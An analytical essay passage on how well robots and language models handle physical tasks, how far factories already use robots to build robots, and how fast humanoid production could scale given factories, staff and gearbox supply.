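In his April talk, *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026), Arkhangelskiy said the best model reached 5% of human throughput. He may have been comparing it with people using their own hands. The robot needed human help about every four minutes.

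Robots struggle more in unfamiliar situations. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested five general robot models, including three from Physical Intelligence, on tasks that require common sense, without extra training. None succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task. Success fell below 20% when the object was hidden or covered, and to zero when it was inside something else, though that test may have been too different from the models' training to be informative. Factories can avoid some of these problems by keeping parts in fixed places, but repair crews and builders often can't.

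### General language models as controllers

The evidence changed quickly in the second half of 2026, when general language models began to control robots directly. In July, the AI company Anthropic reported that such models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints themselves. The best one succeeded in 5.5% of trials on LIBERO, a standard set of tasks for a robot arm, compared with 86% for a specialised robot model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Understanding Robots, Astra put a block into a bowl 95% of the time in one test by the independent evaluator Robocurve, up from 5% for Anthropic's Fable 5.

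Astra did best on tasks that depended more on knowledge than on fine control. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that it did very well at arranging number tiles into the largest possible number but poorly at tasks such as inserting tubes into a rack. Astra also paused for seconds at a time between movements.

In November, Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranked two newer language models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, above every specialised robot model. Playground, which evaluates robot models for developers, combines many benchmarks into one index. On five benchmarks Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best model completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months. The leading model's results on precision tasks also improved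 sharply, after a year without measurable progress.

Playground's data provide a fairly direct test of whether dexterity follows from intelligence. Across 21 language models, better coders usually control robots better, with a rank correlation of 0.81. Part of this correlation comes from the method, since the models control robots by writing code. But the newest leading models control robots much better than their coding and general intelligence scores predict. Between two versions of Astra, the average coding percentile rose by 7 points and the robot rating by 317, where a 400-point gain multiplies the odds of outscoring a rival by ten. Between two versions of Google's Gemini 4, the coding percentile rose by 20 points and the robot rating by only 70.

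Playground suspects that some developers trained their latest models specifically to control robots, but public results can't confirm this. If they did, dexterity takes deliberate training as well as general intelligence. That training would seem to work quickly, though, because the two leading models came out within eight days of each other, only months after models that mostly failed.

Even highly rated systems still fail often. The best language model fully completes only one in ten of the hardest tasks in a benchmark with real robots. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. That is $230 an hour, nearly eight times the $30 an hour that Binder uses for a human worker.

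Grasping remains a particular weakness. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, had nine of them control a simulated humanoid while separate software kept it balanced. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, completing 61 of 100 attempts (Laurente-Ticong, *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*). No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and together they loaded only five dishes in 90 dishwasher trials. Whenever they put a box on a shelf, they pressed it between the robot's palms and didn't use its fingers.

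Better controls can improve performance even if the model stays the same. In a Robocurve experiment with real robot arms, Astra had to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in five of ten attempts with the original controls, in a median time of 16.6 minutes. With new controls that let it adjust the arm's speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all ten, in 4 minutes. The sample is small, and 4 minutes is still very slow, but the gain fits Binder's view that redesigning the work can compensate for a lack of skill.

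### Robots at work

A demonstration may show only a robot's best attempt, so the time robots spend on real jobs is more informative. Most figures on this come from the companies involved.

At BMW's plant in South Carolina, a Figure humanoid picked up sheet-metal parts and positioned them for welding during a ten-month pilot in 2025. It moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or one every 50 seconds, according to Market Business News. The pilot shows that a humanoid can do one repetitive job for months, behind extra safety barriers. If a single robot did all the work, it ran for about 17% of the hours in those ten months, while Binder's robots work around the clock.

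According to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026), Physical Intelligence's π0.6 model ran a laundry-folding robot at a cleaning business without help 92% of the time and packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse. The warehouse partner, quoted by Physical Intelligence, reports that each new model has raised speed and reliability, but the partner still keeps a team of people to intervene remotely. Goldberg says Ambi's sorting machines run by themselves, except that they drop a package a few times an hour. These machines combine learned models with conventional engineering and do a much narrower job.

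How often robots fail determines how much human labour they can save. Suppose a robot does one task a minute and each failure takes a person five minutes to fix.

| Tasks completed without help | Failures in eight hours of robot work | Hours of robot work per hour of human help |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48 | 2 |
| 99% | About 5 | 20 |
| 99.9% | About one every two days | 200 |

If the laundry robot works without help 92% of the time, it would do about 11 hours of work for each hour of help. That would save a laundry a lot of labor, but an economy of such robots could double only three or four times before it ran short of helpers. Robots also need repairs, which the table doesn't include.

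Low speed would matter less than unreliability. If robots were completely reliable but took seven times as long as people, the economy would need seven times as many of them to do the same work. In Binder's calculation, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computing lengthens the doubling time only from under 11 months to 18.

### Factories without humanoids

In *Toward deep automation*, published in AI Prospects, the engineer Eric Drexler argues that this focus on hands is largely mistaken. He points out that simple, specialised machines already make most of the movements in a modern factory. Humanoids could fill the remaining human jobs in buildings designed for people.

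Drexler illustrates this with a product that takes 1,000 movements to make. A factory could use 1,000 general-purpose robots, each making the whole product, or pass the product along a chain of 1,000 devices that each make one movement. If a device costs a hundredth as much as a robot, the whole chain costs as much as ten robots. If each device also moves ten times as fast as a robot, the chain does the work of 10,000 robots, so its output per dollar is 1,000 times higher. The prices and speeds are his assumptions, but the advantage of specialised machines in mass production is real.

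Such chains are expensive to design, so Drexler expects AI to matter most in designing machinery. An AI could also design the machines so that existing automatic tools can make their parts. This approach needs much less dexterity than Brooks envisions, and design is a kind of cognitive work in which AI has improved quickly.

People or dexterous robots would still have to assemble and install the specialised machines. Drexler considers this work hard to automate but not very important, because it happens only once for each machine. It does matter little in an economy that builds few new factories, but if industry doubled every year, half of all machines would be less than a year old, and installing them would be one of the largest jobs in the economy. In Binder's fast-growing economy, construction alone makes up almost a fifth of output. Rapid growth would therefore increase the need for dexterity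 in building factories, even as specialised machines reduced it in making goods.

### How far physical work could lag

By August 2026, according to Binder, researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. Robots that could do a comparable share of manual work were far less common and reliable, so there is clearly a lag, but its length is harder to estimate.

Playground calculates that if progress continues at its pace since September, the best model will finish about nine in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks within a year, with each task taking about 3 minutes and costing $12. At the average pace of the past two years, it would finish only about a quarter. The faster projection depends mostly on two models, which is weak evidence for a year of exponential progress. Even nine in ten would fall far short of the table's requirements for production with few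 people.

Turning a working demonstration into a reliable product has taken much longer in the past. Holson proposed fifteen household tasks as a test for humanoids, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* reports that robots passed within months. Holson then shortened his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six. He didn't shorten it further because reliability and safety take time. He gives the example of Waymo, which had cars driving on public roads in 2009 but didn't sell him a ride until 2024.

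Robots should master factory work sooner than housework, since factory owners can fence off the robots, keep the lighting constant and put each part in the same place. For factory work, a lag of several years after AI masters most office jobs seems more plausible than a few months or several decades. Installation and repair could take longer because every site differs and mistakes are costly. But robots are already improving, so some of the needed progress may come before AGI, and capable AI could speed up the rest by generating training data and designing better grippers. In the meantime, people would do the remaining manual work, perhaps directed by AI, as Shulman and Forethought imagine.

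## Robot factories that already use robots

Robots have helped make other robots for more than forty years. In January 1981 the Japanese company FANUC, which makes industrial robots and controls for machine tools, opened a $38 million robot factory near Mount Fuji that ran without people for one or two of its three daily shifts. According to Freitas and Merkle, the factory failed economically and eventually closed, but FANUC revived the idea in April 1998. In the new plant, a two-armed robot assembled smaller robots, using a three-dimensional vision sensor and six force sensors to correct errors in position.

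### What runs unattended at FANUC

In IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025), the AI researcher Toby Walsh writes that robots have assembled FANUC robots around the clock since 2001, without lights, heat or human supervision. FANUC's own documents support a narrower claim. Its *Integrated Report 2025* (2025) dates unmanned machining at night to 1980 and unmanned runs of 720 hours, or 30 days, to 2002. The long runs took place in "robot cells", which in FANUC's factories are groups of machine tools that robots load and unload. The 30 days without people therefore seem to refer to cutting metal parts, not assembling robots. Thirty days is probably also a maximum, since FANUC's *Introduction of Factories* now mentions only "long hours, including nights and weekends".

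FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes how one of these plants makes robot parts. Robots pick raw workpieces out of bins with magnets or suction. Thirteen cells, each with four to six machine tools and as many robots, cut the pieces to shape. A large robot then holds each part while a small one removes the rough edges, and a conveyor carries the finished parts to the robot factory next door. If a camera fails to find a part, the cell tries again instead of stopping. FANUC still finds visual inspection and screw checks difficult to automate.

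Full automation has also taken a long time to refine. FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* describes a plant that opened in 2000, where robots cut, bend, weld and paint the cabinets for robot controllers. FANUC spent the next two decades reducing short stoppages and cable faults. It now aims to run the plant for long hours "with minimal staff", so the plant would still need some people.

Robots do all the work of assembling FANUC's servo amplifiers, the electronics that drive a robot's motors. They also do much of the work on the motors. People still work alongside robots to assemble heavy parts of FANUC's moulding machines and the spindles of its machining centres.

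The evidence that robots assemble other robots is mixed. In Controls, Drives & Automation's *Leading by example* (2021), the head of FANUC Europe said that robots were assembling new robots at one of the company's factories. Assembly's *Lights Out Automation* reports runs of up to 600 hours there, with people present only for maintenance and problems. But FANUC's description of its robot factories mentions only automatic transport and testing after assembly. On the same page, the company advertises that robots assemble several of its other products, so people probably still do some of the work of assembling its robots.

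### General Motors and Tesla

General Motors tried to build a factory without workers in the 1980s. Its chairman, Roger Smith, wanted to catch up with Japanese rivals, and in 1982 GM and FANUC founded a robot company. GM's Vanguard plant in Saginaw, Michigan, began making axles in 1986 with more than 50 robots. GM planned to run it with only 42 hourly workers on two shifts and none on the third. In tests, the plant switched from one axle design to another in under ten minutes. But according to Assembly magazine, it never ran entirely without people, and GM closed it in 1992.

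The Economist's *Manufacturing's 'ChatGPT moment' has arrived* (2026) attributes the problems at Saginaw to robots that could not tell car models apart or fit bumpers. Saginaw was an axle plant and did not fit bumpers, so these failures probably happened at another GM factory. An engineer at NIST, the American standards institute, gives a more general explanation: computers were too weak, many robots were unreliable, and engineers could not simulate a production line before building it.

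Those problems have eased, but others from the same period could return in an industrial explosion. Apple's automated Macintosh factory could not adjust when components became smaller, and IBM's keyboard plant in Texas could not handle product variations. If robots improved as quickly as proponents expect, their factories would constantly have to adapt to new designs.

Tesla could not solve the problem with better hardware alone. In 2018 Elon Musk brought people back to replace robots at the company's factory in Fremont, California. He called its excessive automation a mistake and wrote that "humans are underrated". A McKinsey manufacturing specialist told Assembly that eliminating the last 30% of human operators is inherently expensive. His judgement applies to machines that engineers must program for each task, not to the robots Binder assumes.

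### The new humanoid factories

The Chinese company UBTech began production at a humanoid robot factory in Liuzhou on 12 September 2026. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reports a planned capacity of 10,000 robots a year, with one finished every ten minutes. At that pace, 10,000 robots would take about 1,670 hours, or one eight-hour shift a day for 208 days. UBTech could therefore meet its target without running the line at night or unattended.

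The best-supported claim about UBTech's factory is that humanoid robots move parts around it. Rzeczpospolita's *Roboty tworzą roboty. W Chinach ruszyła pierwsza taka fabryka na świecie* reports that Cruzr robots, which the factory also produces, unload, stack and carry components. Vesti.bg's *Ерата на машините* adds that they work alongside people. In Khaama Press' *China Opens Smart Factory Where Humanoid Robots Build Other Robots*, company officials make the stronger claim that robots with cameras and touch sensors pick up small components and install them. The factory also has ordinary robot arms, which may do much of this installation. Kanchwala (2026), in *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory*, says the robots assist with manufacturing, testing and storage in the current phase.

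Leju Robotics and Dongfang Precision have a line in Foshan that can finish a humanoid robot every 30 minutes. People's Daily Online's *Automated humanoids production line in place* reports that machines do 92% of the "key processes", without defining the term. The line has 24 assembly stages and 77 inspection steps, according to Fox News' *Humanoid robots hit mass production in China*. A photograph in People's Daily Online's *Humanoid robots fuel growth of related industries* (2026) shows staff testing the finished robots. The automation consists of driverless carts, cameras and force-controlled assembly equipment, none of which has to be humanoid.

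In the United States, Figure's *BotQ* announced a factory whose first line would be able to make 12,000 humanoids a year. Xataka On's *Figure Develops a System for Large Scale Production of Humanoid Robots* reported that humanoids would help build other humanoids there. Figure has since delivered more than 350 of its third-generation robots and raised production from one a day to one an hour, which is still below the announced capacity because it comes to 8,760 a year even around the clock. The higher rate does not show that humanoids have started working on the line. Similarly, Fox News credits AgiBot, another Chinese maker, with 10,000 robots, but that total does not show whether humanoids helped assemble them.

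### From the assembly hall back to the mine

FANUC makes an unusually large share of its robots' parts but depends on many other companies. FANUC's *Factories* lists plants for controls, motors, sensors and machined parts, but none for gearboxes, chips or steel. UBTech depends on Chinese suppliers of gears, actuators and sensors.

Precision gearboxes move a robot's joints. Machining cells like those at Tsukuba could do much of the gear cutting unattended. Assembling and inspecting the parts is harder to automate, though Leju's line reportedly assembles its most precise transmission components to within 0.02 millimetres. People still have to set up the machines, replace worn tools and find the cause of defects.

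Motor production is more automated. Robots at FANUC cast and press the metal parts, then assemble, test and pack the motors. *Fanuc switches to robot assembly* (Hartley, 1983) already described a factory where many robots assembled motors. However, the copper and magnets in a motor come from mines and refineries that employ human workers.

Chip plants have an extra reason to automate, because people contaminate the product. Freitas and Merkle wrote in 2004 that this was pushing these plants closer to 100% automation. The work left to people includes maintaining the equipment, which often requires the unwritten knowledge that Lee described in his debate with Cotra. Other people build that equipment.

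In steelmaking, a small crew can supervise a continuous process from a control room, but other crews reline the furnaces and repair the rolling mills. Driverless trucks already carry ore in some Australian mines, though mechanics still repair them. Rio Tinto found other work for 100 drivers the trucks replaced at one site. According to Walsh, automation has cut the typical crew at an oil well from 20 people to five.

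At each of these steps, machines do most of the repetitive work and people do most of the repair, inspection and setup. Work is divided similarly in the factories that supply the machines. For example, FANUC's machining centres can cut parts for robots, but people still help assemble the machining centres' own spindles.

### Why robot assembly changes so little

In 2021 FANUC used more than 4,000 robots in its own factories. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *FANUC produces 750,000th robot*, the company was making about 8,000 robots a month around that time. If making robots required only other robots, FANUC's could have doubled their number in about two weeks.

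FANUC has grown far more slowly than that, with sales rising by less than 3% a year between the years ending in March 2016 and March 2025. In the last of those years, it invested ¥40 billion, while its existing capital lost ¥46 billion in value. It could make 11,000 robots a month when it was making 8,000, so demand seems to have limited its growth more than a shortage of robots did.

Even with unlimited demand, automating the rest of FANUC would help only a little. Robots bring in 41% of the company's sales. If the same share of its 10,113 employees work on robots for 1,900 hours a year each, a robot takes about 80 hours of their time, including design and sales. Each robot brings in about ¥3.4 million. If half of that goes to wages across the supply chain, at ¥3,000 an hour, a robot takes about 570 hours of human work in total, most of it done outside FANUC.

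If FANUC needed no employees, its suppliers would still need 490 hours of labor per robot. The same total number of workers across the supply chain could then make 16% more robots, a one-time gain of less than a quarter of a doubling. These figures combine data from different years with guesses about wages, but the result would be similar unless FANUC's own staff did most of the work.

Figure went from making one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days, doubling its production rate about every 26 days. This can look like an exception, but a few hundred robots need few parts, which suppliers could presumably provide without building new factories.

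### Signs that the loop is closing

The percentage of tasks automated is a poor measure of progress because it depends on how the work is divided into tasks. The consultancy A.T. Kearney and Drishti, an AI company, found that people still do 72% of manufacturing tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines do 81% of tasks across American business. A better measure is the number of human hours needed to make one robot, including the hours spent producing its parts and materials and replacing worn-out machines.

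Input-output tables make it possible to add up these hours. In the two-industry economy used to explain Binder's calculation, suppose that workers spend 36 seconds on each dollar of steel and 36 seconds on each dollar of machines. Let x be the total work in a dollar of steel and y the total work in a dollar of machines, both in seconds. Then

x = 36 + 0.2x + 0.08y

y = 36 + 0.4x + 0.06y.

The last term in each line is the work needed to replace the tenth of the machines that wears out each year. The solution is y = 60, so a dollar of machines takes a minute of work in all. If the machine factories needed no workers, y would fall to 20 seconds, and this remaining third would all be work in the steel mills.

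The Siemens factory in Amberg, Germany, is a leading example of automation. According to The Economist, it makes about 20 times as much as it did in 1989 with roughly the same number of workers, so its labor hours per unit have halved about every eight years. To double output annually with a constant workforce, it would have to halve them every year. These figures count only Siemens' own workers at the plant, not its suppliers'.

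FANUC's published figures show no sign that building a robot now takes fewer hours of human labor. Its workforce grew by 60% between 2016 and 2025, while its sales grew by 28%. These figures aren't enough to work out the hours per robot, because many of the new employees may work in sales and service, and the number of robots may have grown faster than sales if prices fell. But a company whose robots were taking over the work of building robots should be able to publish the hours of human labor each one takes.

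A count of the human hours needed to make each robot would have to include remote operators and repair crews. It would also have to include suppliers, because a robot maker can reduce its own hours by buying more parts. The hours needed to build and equip the next robot factory should be counted separately. The hours per robot can fall within months on a new line as its staff gain experience, but if the hours per new factory also fell year after year, machines would be taking over the work of building factories as well as making robots.

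## Epoch's estimate of robot production and how fast it could rise

Until machines can build robot factories themselves, companies with human staff have to make the first millions of robots. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated for Epoch AI how quickly companies could do this. They suppose that humanoids, or arms on moving bases, suddenly become able to do most manual work. Buyers would then want far more robots than exist, money would hardly limit production, and the pace would depend on factories, staff and parts.

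The estimate starts from what manufacturers made in 2025.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly production, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds ("robot dogs") | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million a year in 2031. Denain and Rivière consider this trend a poor guide to future production. Manufacturers started from a few hundred robots a year, so one new production line could double the industry's output. Most buyers also wanted the robots for research or marketing, because current humanoids can do little useful work. Those uses won't absorb millions of robots, so growth can continue only if other customers start buying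 them. The trend is still some evidence of further growth, since humanoid makers have barely begun to invest in automated lines and better supply chains.

Denain and Rivière trust the figures for quadrupeds more, because companies use these robots for inspection and security. But their total may be too high. They put the Chinese company Unitree's share of the world market at about 40%, which would be 32,000 quadrupeds in 2025. According to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* (2026), Unitree sold 17,946 in the first nine months of that year, a pace of about 24,000 a year. So either Unitree's share is smaller or the world made closer to 60,000 quadrupeds.

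Robotic arms are a mature product. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counted more than 600,000 new industrial robots in 2025, up 11%, in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). It forecasts 655,000 for 2026 and 806,000 for 2029, a rate at which yearly installations would double in ten years. The consultancy Deloitte thinks yearly installations could reach a million by 2030, although it had expected only 500,000 for 2025.

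### Shipments in 2026

Humanoid shipments have kept growing at almost the same pace. The market research firm Counterpoint counted over 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly 300% more than a year earlier, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). Manufacturers shipped another 16,000 in the third quarter, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, more than three times Denain and Rivière's figure for 2025. At that rate, shipments double about every seven months.

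Most of these humanoid robots still don't do factory work. In the first half of the year, 33.6% went to entertainment, 27% to research and producing training data, 19% to guiding visitors, 12.8% to manufacturing and 4.9% to logistics, according to Counterpoint's breakdown in *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). Factories and warehouses therefore took about 3,900 humanoids in six months, while factories were installing about 300,000 ordinary industrial robots every six months.

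The growth in the third quarter came mainly from parks, shops and reception desks. UBTech's share of shipments rose from 4.4% to 19.8%, helped by a new line of lifelike robots for receptions and exhibitions. These shares imply that UBTech alone accounted for more than half of the increase over the average quarter earlier in the year. AgiBot, the largest maker, shipped about as many robots per quarter as before. Counterpoint says humanoid use in factories and warehouses is still at the proof-of-concept stage, and expects clearer growth there in the first half of 2027.

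Another research firm, Smart Analytics Global, put industrial and commercial uses at more than 70% of shipments, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). The two firms may disagree less than they seem to, because uses other than research and data also make up 70% of Counterpoint's breakdown. Smart Analytics Global's "commercial" category may therefore include uses such as dancing at a trade fair.

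The totals also depend on which robots count as humanoids. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) counts only about 7,000 humanoids sold in 2025 because it excludes robots under 140 centimetres and those meant for research or entertainment. Yet IFR's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, said that research institutions and companies collecting data had bought many of the humanoids sold that year, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026). She said carmakers were testing them in single or double digits per plant. Counterpoint's broader count includes humanoids on wheels, which Unitree thinks should not qualify.

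Unitree's accounts suggest the early demand may be running out. Its revenue more than quadrupled in 2025 but grew only 56% in the first nine months of 2026, and its profit excluding one-off items fell 19%, according to Global Times' *Unitree's post-IPO results show strong revenue growth* (2026). The company warned in its prospectus that cooling demand for rented robots could set off a price war.

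### Prices, costs and targets

Unitree's stock market listing in August 2026 makes it possible to separate a humanoid's selling price from its production cost. The company sold 5,632 humanoids between 2023 and 2025, according to Xinhua's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). It sold 5,217 of them in 2025, when humanoids brought in 868 million yuan, based on figures in Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026). The average price in 2025 was about 166,000 yuan, or $24,000, down from 260,700 yuan in 2024.

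Production costs are much lower than the price. 郑 (2026), in *宇树科技 IPO路演*, reports that Unitree's gross margin on humanoids, the share of the price left after production costs, was 63.18% in 2025. That implies parts and manufacturing cost about 61,000 yuan ($9,000) per robot, excluding research and sales.

| | Humanoid | Dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Selling price | Unitree average, 2025 | 24,000 |
| Selling price | Unitree G1, cheapest version | 12,500 |
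| Selling price | Unitree R1 Air | 4,400 |
| Production cost | Unitree average, 2025 | 9,000 |
| Price target | Tesla Optimus, at full-scale production | 20,000–30,000 |

The Tesla figure, which the blog stephenvantran (2026) attributes to Elon Musk, is a promise about a robot that Tesla had not sold to the public by March 2026.

Prices seem to have fallen further in 2026. Unitree's revenue in the first half of the year was about 1.15 billion yuan, and research firms say it shipped 5,900 to 7,000 humanoids. If humanoids still brought in about half of the revenue, they sold for an average of 85,000 to 100,000 yuan, or about $12,500 to $15,000. AgiBot's robots may cost more. By its own figures in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), the company took in nearly 2 billion yuan while shipping 9,700 humanoids, so the average price could have been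 as high as $30,000.

When Binder prices a robot at $30,000, he assumes a more capable worker than the cheap models. The Standard's *What is Unitree and why are China's humanoid robot makers racing* (2026) reports that humanoids still struggle with reliability, dexterity and long periods of varied work without human help. Unitree lists endurance and safety among the obstacles to wider use. Dexterous hands are an add-on, according to ChinaTalk's *Unitree Goes Public* (2026), and they could multiply the number of motors and gears in a robot. A humanoid that could do a full day's factory work would probably cost considerably more than $9,000 to make with present methods.

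Robots should become cheaper to make as production grows, but Unitree's costs have so far fallen more slowly than is usually assumed. *How quickly could robots scale up?* (Todd, 2025) assumes that a humanoid initially costs $100,000 and that the cost falls by 20% with each doubling of production. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, which would bring the cost down to about $10,700. Unitree's production cost per humanoid fell from about 80,000 yuan in 2024 to 61,000 in 2025, while its cumulative sales doubled almost four times. That is a fall of only about 7% per doubling, at which rate ten doublings would only halve Todd's $100,000. This comparison covers just one year, and the mix of models changed during it, but the shift was towards smaller robots, which by itself should have lowered the average cost.

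### Factories and staff

Factory space doesn't seem to be limiting production at present. Leju shipped about 640 humanoids in the first half of 2026, going by its 2.9% share of Counterpoint's total. Its line in Foshan can reportedly finish one every 30 minutes, which would produce that many in eight 40-hour weeks. Figure's line had a rate of one robot an hour, but its expected weekly output was only about 55, according to CNMRA. Unitree planned to spend about 85% of the 4.2 billion yuan it first sought from investors on research into AI models and robot bodies, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree plans $610 million China IPO amid humanoid robot boom* (2026). It would presumably have planned to spend more on factories if it expected to run short of capacity.

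If demand surged, factories would be the first constraint. Denain and Rivière estimate that companies in China could build one in six to nine months if cost were no constraint, although 10 to 12 months is more usual. Their main example is Tesla's Shanghai plant, which by their count took eight months from groundbreaking to the first trial cars. Other building times given for this plant presumably run to different milestones. In most Western countries, a comparable project takes two years or more, but converting an existing car plant takes six to ten months. Ford, for example, took eight to ten months to convert its Louisville plant to electric vehicles.

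Denain and Rivière estimate how many factories the world would need to build ten million humanoids a year. They start from RoboFab, a US plant that belongs to the humanoid maker Agility and has 70,000 square feet and a target of 10,000 robots a year. They assume it could make 6,000, or 0.09 per square foot, which is close to the 0.1 cars per square foot that car factories make. At that rate, ten million humanoids a year would need about 110 million square feet, which they equate with 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. RoboFab now makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, so the estimate relies mainly on the comparison with car factories.

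Building the 20 factories would take 40,000 people, at 2,000 per site. Denain and Rivière expect that running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000, by analogy with battery and car plants. Few of the jobs require advanced skills, and companies could train people while the factories were going up.

The staffing estimate of 8 to 24 hours of work per robot looks low. FANUC's employees spend about 80 hours on each robot, including design and sales, by the rough calculation in the previous section. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and at that ratio 10 million robots a year would need about 800,000 workers. Denain and Rivière acknowledge that RoboFab's plans imply a higher figure than theirs, but expect larger plants to be more efficient. Even 800,000 workers would be a modest number for a country like China, so staffing would still not be the main obstacle.

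### The gearbox limit

Most robot parts are already plentiful. Manufacturers make 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The scarcest parts are precision gearboxes called reducers. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force. A reducer slows the rotation and increases the force, so a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid usually has 20 to 40 reducers.

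Denain and Rivière divide the world's yearly output of each part by the number that one fairly simple humanoid needs. Planetary reducers, which carry heavy loads in joints such as the thigh, set one of the tightest limits. The world makes about 3 million a year and each humanoid needs six, so

3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year.

Cycloidal reducers, common in elbows, give the same answer, since 2 million a year at four per robot is also enough for 500,000.

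| Part | Humanoids a year that present world output could supply |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers (wrists and fingers) | 1 million |
| Torque sensors; high-resolution encoders | 1.25 million each |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

All of these limits assume that humanoid makers buy the entire world supply. If other customers bought half of the planetary reducers, the limit would be 250,000 humanoids. Quadruped makers compete for the same reducers, since each quadruped needs four.

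More dexterous hands would make the shortage worse. Each hand in Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators, the units that move the joints. If other makers followed, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. Finger reducers are so small that existing suppliers may not have the machines to make them. But many jobs in warehouses and light manufacturing don't require such hands, and Denain and Rivière point out that robots have done precise work with simple grippers when their software was good enough.

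Denain and Rivière expect the supply of reducers to grow. Reducers need accuracy in micrometres rather than nanometres, and manufacturers can make them without the clean rooms that chips require. Chinese suppliers are already investing heavily and accepting low margins, as they did with solar panels and batteries. Denain and Rivière consider it a reasonable minimum that supply will double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, in line with companies' existing plans. If demand surges, they think output could rise 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Unitree already makes its own reducers, so robot companies don't have to wait for their suppliers to expand.

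The 10- to 30-fold increase is a judgement rather than a count of planned plants. Production of other parts would have to grow along with that of reducers. Ten million humanoids a year would take 20 times today's output of planetary and cycloidal reducers, 8 times that of torque sensors and encoders, nearly 7 times that of roller screws and more than twice that of servo motors. The figures for sensors, screws and motors may be too high, because public data on their production is scarce and probably incomplete.

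The gearbox limit also weakens estimates based on the size of the car industry. According to a summary of his article, Todd argues that manufacturers could reach a billion robots a year within five years by converting car plants, because cars and robots use comparable amounts of material. Shulman also compares the two by mass. But a billion humanoids a year would need 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times present output. Reaching that in five years would require doubling reducer output every five and a half months. Car companies know how to cut gears and could help, but the amount of steel they use is a poor guide to how soon they could make this many small, precise gears.

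### Three years after a surge in demand

Denain and Rivière suppose that the surge comes at the end of 2027, when they expect humanoid production of about 200,000 a year. In their scenario, much of 2028 is spent building factories, and parts shortages begin to ease only after about a year. That leaves about two years of rapid expansion before the end of 2030.

| Yearly rate at the end of 2030 | Clearly achievable | Plausible or ambitious | Hard to reach |
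|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Making more than 15 million humanoids would require things to go unusually well, especially with reducers, and the robots would probably need simple hands. Drone production can expand sooner because it doesn't need purpose-built factories. Ukraine's drone makers started in small workshops and reached an output of over 2 million drones a year.

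Raising production from 200,000 humanoids a year to between 5 and 10 million in three years would mean doubling it every six to eight months. Humanoid production has grown about that fast so far, but this growth would have to start from a much larger base and serve customers who need the robots to do useful work. Forecasts that don't assume a sudden jump in ability are lower. Smart Analytics Global expects half a million humanoids a year by 2030, and Bank of America expects 1.2 million. The bank also forecast 90,000 for 2026, which by Counterpoint's count would require more shipments in the last quarter than in the first three combined.

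As a check, Denain and Rivière look at goods that governments suddenly needed in large numbers, mostly in wartime. American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it, while growth in Soviet tank production rose from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold a year. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor was multiplied by 1.4 to 2.2. For humanoids, they assume that output is doubling every nine months by the end of 2027, which is 2.5-fold growth a year. A similar surge would raise this to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold, and three years of such growth would bring output to roughly 10 to 30 million humanoids a year. The top of this range is hard to defend, because none of their historical examples grew 5.5-fold a year. Even American synthetic rubber, which started from almost nothing, grew only 4.65-fold. Demand for robots that can replace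 workers might be stronger than any wartime order, but a government at war can also compel car companies to make tanks. The lower estimate from factories and parts is the better guide, since it is based on what manufacturers would have to expand.

### Ten million robots and the world's workers

A robot running around the clock would work 8,760 hours a year, compared with about 2,000 for a full-time worker. Ten million such robots could therefore match the hours of about 44 million people, or around 2% at most of the billions who do physical work. Real robots would work fewer hours. If they ran only 17% of the time, as Figure's humanoid at BMW may have done, 10 million of them would match the hours of about 7 million people.

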